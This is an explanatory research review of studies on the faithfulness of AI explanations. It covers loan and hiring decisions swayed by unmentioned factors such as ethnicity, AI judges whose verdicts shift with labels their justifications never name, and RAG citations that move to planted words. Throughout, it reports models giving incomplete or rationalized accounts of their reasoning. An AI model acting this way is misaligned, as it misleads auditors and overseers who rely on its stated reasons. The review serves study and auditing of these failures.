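Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, directly tested whether the reasons small open models give for rejecting an option affect their choices. The candidates were possible answers to a question, each with a short profile, and the model had to say which one it had ruled out and what the profile lacked. Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model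 switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change its choice.

Across 387 such cases from three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three when they had six options instead of four. With six options, even the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the option the model had named than to one it had not mentioned, so part of the effect may come from making any edit to a close rival. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. The stated reasons seem to have influenced the choice somewhat, but not reliably.

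### Searching for factors that go unmentioned

Thirty questions are too few to reveal a factor that shifts decisions by a few percentage points. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for such factors in thousands of decisions. Seven models from 2025 played a loan officer, a university admissions officer and a recruiter deciding whether to interview a software engineer. Each model reasoned step by step and then accepted or rejected each application.

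To start the search, a language model reads 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ in one proposed factor, for example by changing "Christopher" and "he" to "Christina" and "she". A third model removes factors whose edits also change something else. For loans, 152 factors remained.

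The pipeline next drops any factor that a tested model cites as grounds for its decision in more than 30% of its responses to the unedited applications. It tests the remaining factors on growing batches of paired applications, and drops any factor cited in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, where the model accepted one version and rejected the other. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't.

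A remaining factor counts as an unverbalized bias if McNemar's test finds that the flips favour one version. "Bias" here means any systematic influence, fair or not. Testing 80 factors at the usual 5% threshold would produce about four false alarms, so the researchers divide the 5% by the number of factors they test. To check the method, they instructed one model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The pipeline flagged 34 of the secret ones and none of the open ones.

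In the real tests, it reported 52 unverbalized biases, some of which were versions of the same factor. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Across the three tasks, every gender effect favoured women and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but have no direct evidence for this. They also found influences that a conventional bias audit would probably not look for, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. The table gives one example of each main type.

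| Factor favoured | Task | Model | Change in acceptance (points) | Mention rate in flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal writing | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Female applicant | Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
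| Error-free English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |

The pairs where the decision flipped show how a factor can change a decision without appearing in the model's reasoning. In one pair, the two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and neither response cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but the rejection treated it as an insurmountable concern, while the approval treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

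In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found this suspiciously high and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. A difference between any two decisions could be chance, but over 1,490 pairs the differences favoured one version far more often than the other.

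Ethnicity may have changed how Claude interpreted the income. If so, Claude's stated reason was true but incomplete, as "because it is the most thorough" could be in the newspaper example. A loan officer who checked the reasoning line by line would find real figures and a defensible argument.

### How much goes unmentioned?

The unmentioned effects are small, averaging 3.4 percentage points, or about 34 decisions in every 1,000. This is partly because the pipeline sets aside the factors that models mention, and they mention most of the large ones. In one test, moving an applicant's address to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18. In the pairs where the decision flipped, the responses cited these factors every time. Of the factors not reported as biases, the pipeline dropped 83% because the model cited them too often and 17%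 because their effect was too weak.

That is limited evidence in favour of the explanations. The pipeline can drop a factor for being mentioned before establishing that it has any effect, so the 83% doesn't measure how many explanations are correct. The rule about dismissals also misses some cases. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models did, and in loan decisions it sometimes called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A factor could affect Grok's decisions while its reasoning denied this, and the pipeline would still count the factor as mentioned.

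There is also some doubt about the statistics, because only 35 of the 52 biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. But the researchers computed the intervals with a method meant for two separate samples. It ignores that each application appears in both versions, which makes the intervals wider than they need to be. All 52 biases passed McNemar's test, which uses the pairing.

A bigger problem is that chance flips can make a mention rate look too low. The researchers collected one response to each version, and between 5% and 20% of pairs flipped. Even if 20% flipped, a 6-point effect would account for at least 30% of the flips. If every mention of ethnicity fell among those, Claude still named it in less than 6% of the cases where it made the difference, so the finding that Claude usually omits ethnicity holds up. Religion had a smaller effect and more mentions, and by the same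 calculation its true mention rate could be as high as two thirds. The 30% threshold is therefore less strict than it looks, and the evidence is most convincing for the biases with mention rates of 1% or 2%.

A hidden effect of three or four points hardly matters to someone choosing an article to read, but it matters to a bank, because it adds up over thousands of applicants and always favours the same group. An auditor who read only the reasons would see the address and the willingness to learn but miss the ethnicity and the writing style. The auditor also couldn't assume that a factor mentioned in the reasoning for one task would be mentioned in another. English proficiency raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time, while in loan decisions it had a smaller effect and hardly ever appeared in the reasoning.

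### Reasons written before the choice

The models in these loan and hiring tests wrote their reasoning before they decided, so writing the reasons first does not guarantee that they are complete. It might still produce a better record than asking for them afterwards. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used Matton and colleagues' score to compare reasons written before and after the decision, testing three models on 20 questions each from the social bias and medical datasets.

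Reasoning written before the answer scored higher than explanations written afterwards in five of the six comparisons. On the social bias questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 when it reasoned first and 0.42 when it explained afterwards, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.68 and 0.53. The exception was Llama 3 8B on the medical questions, which scored 0.29 when it reasoned first and 0.42 when it explained afterwards. The intervals are very wide because there were so few questions. GPT-4.1-mini's run from 0.32 to 0.91 for reasoning first and from 0.12 to 0.71 for explaining afterwards, so the results favour reasoning first but are not conclusive.

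The order also affected the answers. GPT-4.1-mini got 92% of the medical questions right when it reasoned first and 79% when it answered first. This suggests that the earlier reasoning helped produce the answer. But reasoning can help produce an answer and still leave out a factor that influenced the reasoning, as happened with the janitor's income.

Training a model to reason at length may make it more likely to mention what influenced its answer, at least when the influence is a planted hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models named such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the advantage carries over to factors that nobody planted. They ran their loan test on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model built from the same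 base. Each had three unverbalized biases, and for both models the pipeline set aside 97% of significant factors as mentioned. One of the reasoning model's unverbalized biases favored women, and one of the standard model's favored formal writing. This is one pair of models on one task, but it is a reason to be careful about generalizing from hints, since a professor's opinion in the prompt is a more obvious thing to comment on than the tone of a loan application.

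Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the model has to do the computation in those steps. Its written reasoning should then be harder to separate from the real process. Choosing an article or screening a résumé is seldom that hard, so the written reasoning may leave out some of what determines the choice. Developers also use reasoning text to monitor AI agents at work. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

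## Do AI judges name what moved their verdicts?

Language models also grade writing, including other models' writing. An AI judge reads two or more texts, picks the best or ranks them, and usually adds a short justification. Developers now rely on such judges for leaderboards, safety benchmarks and deployment pipelines because human grading is slow and expensive, according to *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026). *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) notes that others use them to grade student essays, screen job applications and review code. Anyone who wants to dispute a grade has little besides the justification to examine.

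### Invented labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave AI judges information that should not have mattered. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for laypeople, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, they added invented labels for the two texts. Some labels dated the text to 1950 or 2025, and others attributed it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked the better text and gave a reason. The researchers swapped the labels and asked again.

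The researchers' first measure, the verdict shift rate, measures how much the labels changed the choices. With the 2025 label on the first answer and the 1950 label on the second, GPT-4o chose the first answer for 72 of the 100 questions. With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer for 42. The verdict shift rate is the difference, 30 percentage points in favour of the newer label. The researchers describe it as the share of verdicts that flip, but it is a net figure, so the true share may be higher.

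The second measure, the cue acknowledgement rate, is the share of justifications that mention the label. It resembles the mention rates from the loan and hiring tests, but it counts every justification, not only those where the verdict changed. That difference doesn't matter here, because the rate was zero in all 34 combinations of judge, dataset and labels, with 100 verdicts each. The judges wrote instead about clarity, fluency and completeness.

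Dates shifted Gemini's verdicts by 16 points for the answers and 4 for the stories, less than they shifted GPT-4o's. With only 100 pairs, a 4-point shift could easily be chance. For origin, both judges favoured humans over language models and language models over unknown sources. The largest of these shifts was 22 points, between stories labelled human and stories labelled AI when Gemini was the judge. The researchers tried the expert label only with GPT-4o on the factual questions, where it gave answers an 18-point advantage over those labelled as coming from an unknown source.

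*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the results for the date and education labels on the stories. Shifts are in percentage points towards the 2025 label or the "educated" label.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: acknowledged | Education: shift | Education: acknowledged |
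|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B never acknowledged the date label on either dataset. But the study's title is too strong for two of the other models. On the factual questions, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications and the author's education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned them in 57% and 76%. The date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

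A mention also doesn't show that a label mattered. On the factual questions, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its justifications and Gemma in 25%, although swapping the ethnicity labels produced a net shift of only 3 points for Qwen and none for Gemma. The second study counts any explicit reference to the label, so it would presumably include justifications that named the author's ethnicity only to dismiss it. Gender labels had little effect on any judge, and no judge mentioned them, as one would expect if the justifications were faithful.

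### Labels on near-identical summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, put the problem in causal terms. Let X be the texts and C any cue that is irrelevant to their quality, such as a label. A judge is cue-invariant if changing C while X stays fixed alters neither its ranking r nor the measurable features φ of its explanation e:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X].

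Researchers showed five small open models 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair covering the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, but the labels attributed one to a language model and the other to a traditional summarizing program. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The models saw the pairs under five conditions: without labels, with the labels, with the labels reversed, with a credible-looking badge that carried no information, and with the reversed labels followed by a correction.

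Gemma-2-9B split its choices 540 to 460 without labels, but with them it chose the summary labelled as a language model's all 1,000 times. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B did the same. Labels still had an effect when the prompt listed criteria such as accuracy and fluency. Under that prompt, Gemma declared 840 ties without labels and only 215 with them.

The reversed labels make these results harder to interpret. If Gemma had been following the words "language model", reversing the labels should have switched its choices to the other summary, but it picked the same summary as before 800 times. In the main text, Tapwal and colleagues treat this as negligible movement towards the misleading label, but in the appendix they call it strong anchoring. So the labels changed the verdicts, but perhaps not because of their meaning. In another check, with two identical summaries, the judges called a tie at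 least 976 times out of 1,000 despite the labels. Labels may therefore matter mainly when the summaries differ.

Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.5 already means no similarity. That is a surprisingly large change for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. On a more specific measure of whether the wording leaned towards the label, Mistral scored about 0.43 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three models scored no more than about 0.10.

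Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence. It may not change the notes afterwards, and it must use them to score the summaries before it gives a verdict. With this procedure, Gemma called 937 ties without labels and 925 with them. A tie is the right verdict for near-identical summaries, but a judge that called everything a tie would also be unaffected by labels, and it would be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore add a second requirement in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, that a judge's verdict must change when the quality it is supposed to assess changes.

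### An unbiased judge can still give false reasons

Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable explanations. For example, a judge could always pick the longer summary and always explain that it is more accurate. It would pass the test because labels don't change its verdict or explanation, even though accuracy played no part in its choice.

I don't think cue invariance is necessary for faithfulness either. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer has the expert label and writes, "I chose this one because an expert wrote it." Its explanation is correct, but it fails the test because both its verdict and its explanation change with the label. Cue invariance is a good test of whether labels bias a judge, which is a separate question from whether the judge gives its real reasons. Marioriyad and colleagues use a different rate for each question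 in their studies, and they count a shifted verdict as faithful if the judge attributes the shift to the label.

### Does silence mean rationalization?

Because the judges don't acknowledge the labels, Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that they rationalize. A more charitable reading is that a judge may treat the label as evidence of quality. An explanation from 2025 is more likely to be up to date than one from 1950, and an expert's is more likely to be right. The judge's stated reason, "It is more accurate", would then be true but incomplete, as in the newspaper example.

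The prompt also encouraged the judges to leave out the date. It asked for the verdict first and then for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", and being written in 2025 doesn't make a response better, even if it is a sign that it is. This excuse is less convincing for the stories, because a date is weak evidence of a story's quality, yet Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on them shifted by 71 points.

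If labels work as evidence of quality, they should change a judge's ratings of particular qualities. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. Ten recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated sets of 20 ready-made story ingredients that language models had selected from a common pool. Using ready-made ingredients kept writing style from affecting the ratings. A label attributed each set to either the judge itself or another language model. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made the selection. It raised ratings on all four criteria, from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the ingredients depended on one another.

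In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. This is some evidence that the judges weren't simply favouring what they took to be their own work and filling in the ratings to match, since a general preference wouldn't explain the lower feasibility ratings. Still, separate ratings are not fully independent measurements. In an audit of AI essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scores on different traits remained correlated after statistical adjustment, at 0.26 on average.

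Haverals and Martin looked at written reasons instead of ratings. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had language models write their own versions of 30 of these retellings. Fourteen AI judges then chose between Queneau's version and a model's version, once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels changed the verdict in 32.5% of the 5,846 comparisons.

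The judges' reasons also changed when the labels were swapped. When a judge discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched to supporting the other text 30% of the time. Arguments about clarity switched only 9% of the time. Depending on the criterion, 85% to 97% of the switches favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the labels were correct, but dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped.

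This looks like rationalization, but it also fits the charitable reading that the label changes how the judge assesses the words. At least one argument switched sides in 96% of the comparisons where the verdict changed, and in about 1% of those where it didn't. Haverals and Martin point out that the judges chose first and explained afterwards, so we would expect this close match if the reasons followed the verdict.

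A false statement in a judge's explanation doesn't prove that the explanation misreports the reason for the verdict. One of the exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them, yet GPT-4o mini praised it for "effectively omitting" the letter. That mistake could still be the real reason for the choice, since language models are known to be poor at checking individual letters.

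To separate the two readings, an experimenter would have to vary the label and the judge's assessment of quality independently. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did something similar for question answering. They collected a model's reasoning about a question with and without a hint, then paired each piece of reasoning with the other version of the question. When the hint was a professor's suggested answer, reasoning written with the hint present made that answer more likely even after the researchers removed the hint, and even when the reasoning didn't mention it. They conclude that failing to mention a hint isn't enough to show that reasoning is unfaithful. However, their automated check missed about two thirds of mentions, so some of the reasoning they classed as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

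For an AI judge, the experiment would start with two sets of notes on the quality of texts A and B. The judge would write notes₀ without labels and notes₁ with the 2025 label on A and the 1950 label on B. The experimenter would then give the judge the texts with one set of notes, with or without the labels, and compare:

direct effect = P(A wins | labels, notes₀) − P(A wins | no labels, notes₀)

effect through the notes = P(A wins | no labels, notes₁) − P(A wins | no labels, notes₀).

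If the labels affect the verdict mainly by changing the judge's notes, the qualities the judge cites are real reasons, and the label is a hidden cause behind them. If the direct effect is large, the labels change the verdict without changing the recorded assessment of quality, so a justification that cites only quality would leave out some or all of the real reason.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI judges. Gupta and colleagues tested a judge that reasons before its verdict and found that its written reasoning never mentioned the framing that had shifted its verdicts, but they did not separate the two effects. The evidence-first procedure that Tapwal and colleagues propose already separates the notes from the verdict, so the experiment would only require exchanging the notes. The result would not apply to judges that give the verdict first, as in *The Silent Judge*, because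 they write their reasons too late to affect the verdict.

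## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

AI search tools and many chatbots attach citations to their statements. Most of them use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers from these documents and marks its statements with numbers such as [1]. Readers normally take [1] to mean that document 1 supports the statement and that the model got the statement from it. The second claim is about how the model produced its output, so a citation is a kind of very short self-explanation. Readers can open the document to check whether it supports the statement, but this won't show them whether the model got the statement from there.

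### Right for the wrong reason

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues used an example to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). A longer version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, appeared in 2025. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search component returns two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites document 1. It may have taken the answer from that document, or it may have known the answer from its training and then picked a document that agreed. The output is the same and the citation is correct in both cases, but the citation is faithful only if the document helped to produce the answer. If the model cited document 2 because the word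 "Berlin" appears in it, the citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. Earlier evaluations focused on whether the document supports the claim, usually using a program that judges whether one text implies another.

The causal condition is hard to apply to the Berlin example. Any current model would give the same answer without document 1, so under the counterfactual definition the document is not a causal factor, even if the model copied the word from it. When a model's memory and its documents agree, the answer could have come from either.

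Whether the model used document 1 or its memory hardly matters for the capital of Germany, because a reader who opens the document will find the fact confirmed either way. Wallat and colleagues are more worried about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and many readers will judge an answer by the reputation of its source. If the model answered from memory, citing a respected journal makes the answer look better founded than it is. A model that starts from its answer and looks for a matching document may also pass over documents that disagree.

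Some systems write the answer first, then run a separate search for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues describe the resulting citations as unfaithful by design, because they can't reflect how the model wrote the answer. At best, the search happens to return a document the model had used. Other systems have the model write its citations along with the answer, and these may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

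On measures other than faithfulness, attaching citations afterwards often works better. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the more advanced of the after-the-fact methods included 75% of the sources it should have cited, with a correctness score of 42%. The corresponding method that cited while writing scored 37% and 21%. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing was more often correct (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the sources (27% against 74%). Saxena and colleagues recommend attaching citations afterwards in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and law, the same fields that worry Wallat and colleagues. The study did not measure faithfulness, and citations attached afterwards are unfaithful by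 design. Both positions are reasonable. Someone who wants to verify a statement needs a document that supports it, and a separate search may find a better one than the model used.

### Planting words in the wrong document

Adding irrelevant text to the input should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave the model 1,444 real questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages.

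One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where the name made no sense, and included this passage in the input. The model gave the same answer and now cited three passages, including the one about Nixon.

When the researchers planted words in random passages, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for some other statement.

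The abstract reports this result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which is too strong. The figure is the share of one kind of altered passage that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations may have been faithful. The figure also leaves out the cases, about a third of the total, in which the original statement did not reappear in the new answer. Counting those, the model cited 273 of 702 altered passages, or 39%.

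The researchers also checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answers. The model reproduced its statement in only 14% to 21% of cases when given just the altered passage, so most of these passages did not contain enough information. But when given just the passages it had originally cited, the model reproduced the statement less than half the time, far less often than the researchers had expected. They suggest that the model's answers are unstable, and that some of the original citations may have been unfaithful. Instability is also a problem for the main test, because some citations might have changed without any planted words.

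### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the missing control. The model answered each question from five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. The researchers took four consecutive words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and added them to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. (They always took the four-word run with the most letters.) When they asked the question again, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the input and supported the answer.

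To score a case, they find the sentence in the new answer that most resembles the original and check whether it cites the altered passage. Then they subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage when it contains no planted words:

attributable rate = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | no words planted).

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero. Deleting the four words restores the original input exactly, and the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The results for this version vary a lot between datasets.

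| Dataset | Source of passages | Sentences tested | Citation moved to the planted words | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

The rate differed between datasets even though the model, the prompt and the scoring stayed the same, so a rate from one dataset should not be quoted as a property of the model. RAGTruth has longer answers and uses web pages instead of Wikipedia articles, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains its low rate.

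The control matters most in another version of the test, where they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the rate was 100% without planted words, because they had selected these passages for being cited, and 79% to 90% with them. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, so the high rate is not evidence of post-hoc rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the rate attributable to the planted words was 11% to 20%, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues used this stricter count when they reported 55% for the same kind of passage, so this control does not account for their result.

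Khan and Bhuyan's rates may be so much lower than those for Command R+ partly because they tested a different model and counted every case, including those in which the planted words did not reappear in the answer. Their format probably also lowered the rates. Command R+ could add the altered passage to its existing citations, as it did with the Nixon speech, but Qwen was allowed only one citation per sentence, so it had to drop the original to cite the altered passage.

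### Does training for correct answers help?

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many questions, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one. An agent that gets better at finding answers in documents might also get better at citing the right document.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, and compared each with the Qwen model that all three started from. On Natural Questions, the citation moved in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, against 14.0% for the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the original model on any dataset. R-Search did slightly worse on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where its rate was 5.9% against 2.9%. The lack of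 improvement isn't surprising, since none of the rewards depended on the citations.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which is half of the original model's rate on Natural Questions. It could therefore easily have missed the effect of training that cut the rate by a third. The researchers also switched off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same passages. This made the comparison fair, but it leaves open whether the agents cite more faithfully when they choose what to read.

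### What a moved citation proves

The model switched its citation to a cartoon summary when four copied words were planted there, which is a bad sign. If the model's citations depended on where its answers came from, the planted words should have made no difference. Still, Khan and Bhuyan go beyond their evidence when they conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful.

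The cartoon summary didn't contribute to the first answer, so it probably didn't contribute to the second, and the new citation is probably unfaithful. This is only weak evidence about the original citation. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen its citation by a separate process that looks for matching words. Without planted words, such a process would usually pick the right passage, because the passage that supplied an answer tends to share many words with it. A citation that doesn't change may also be unfaithful, since the model could have answered from memory and cited the article about Ledger because it was the closest match.

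Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have added the new citations because it was following instructions. The prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and after the planting, the cartoon summary did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the" in a text about the Joker. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applied. It is less plausible for passages on unrelated subjects, and the rates for those were lower, at 10.8% on Natural Questions and 2.1% on RAGTruth. Command R+ showed a much larger gap, between 12% for random passages and 57% for relevant ones. Some of the citations in these tests may therefore reflect a loose standard for what counts as support.

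### Changing the fact or removing the source

Changing the fact in the documents is a more direct test of whether a model used them. Wallat and colleagues proposed this but left it for future work, because they thought it would require a better understanding of the model's internal processes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran such a test using only the model's answers. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it reports the false number, and relied on memory if it repeats the original.

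When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, and cited two of those passages. The answer is obviously wrong, but the citations are faithful. When the passages were edited to say that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, the model answered 1037 and cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. Among the Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% or more of their answers from memory, about as often as to their other answers, so having a citation did not help distinguish the two.

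These rates depend on how far the false number is from the truth. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the dates were two to five years off, compared with 16.3% when they were 120 to 200 years off. Ignoring an impossible date is good judgement, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often the model answers from memory. The 14-billion-parameter model often gave the false date but noted that it looked wrong. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date and added that the information might contain an error.

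This result is more favorable to citations than the planted-words result. When the passages contradicted what a model had learned in training, it usually followed the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. But the researchers altered every passage at once, so the test shows that an answer came from the passages but not whether it came from the one cited. The test also creates a conflict that is uncommon in ordinary use, and nobody has run it on the largest commercial models.

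In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) removed the sources that AI agents cited. The agents answered questions by exploring a knowledge graph, a network of linked entities such as people and places, and cited about two entities per answer. For the basic agent, deleting the cited entities changed 76% of the answers and cut accuracy from 76% to 36%. Deleting an equal number of uncited items changed 31% of the answers, and accuracy was 84%. The basic agent's answers evidently depended on the entities it cited. They also depended on material it looked up but never cited. When only the cited entities remained, its accuracy fell to 68%, and the accuracy of two agents with stricter citation rules fell to 28% and 24%. These figures are rough because the test used only 25 questions.

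### Inside one small model

All of these tests compare inputs with outputs. Van Dort and Heuss argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) that such comparisons can never establish faithfulness, and they used a technique called activation patching to examine the computation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the components of each layer compute numbers, called activations, for every token. To patch a component, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies the component's activations from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run's output becomes more like the first's, the component carries information that contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

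In one of their examples, the question was "What is the capital of Uganda?" In one run, the input included the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it included an irrelevant sentence of the same form. The prompt told the model to add the citation [1] only if it had used the document. The researchers measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which begins a citation, to a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They scored each patch as

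score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is the strength of that preference in the run concerned. Suppose it is +4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and +1 after a patch into the irrelevant run. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the tendency to cite.

They found no single component that determines whether the model cites. In the first layer, the model processes the word "Uganda" in the document, and information from there reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, yet patching the activations at that word was enough to restore or remove the citation. These activations seem to encode that the document mentions the thing the question is about. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite,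 but restoring any single one usually brought back only 10% to 30%. Later layers combine these signals to determine whether the model writes a bracket or a full stop.

The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most important, as they should have been if the citation depended on the model having taken its answer from the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may decide whether to cite largely by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Such a process could also explain why a citation would move to a cartoon summary containing Heath Ledger's name, although that case involved a different model.

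The researchers checked that they had found the right components by strengthening or weakening them. Multiplying the output of the components that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations. Reducing the output of the most important ones to 60% removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there. On 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components clearly affect whether a citation appears, but that doesn't make the citations faithful, because a model could cite the right document more often while answering from memory.

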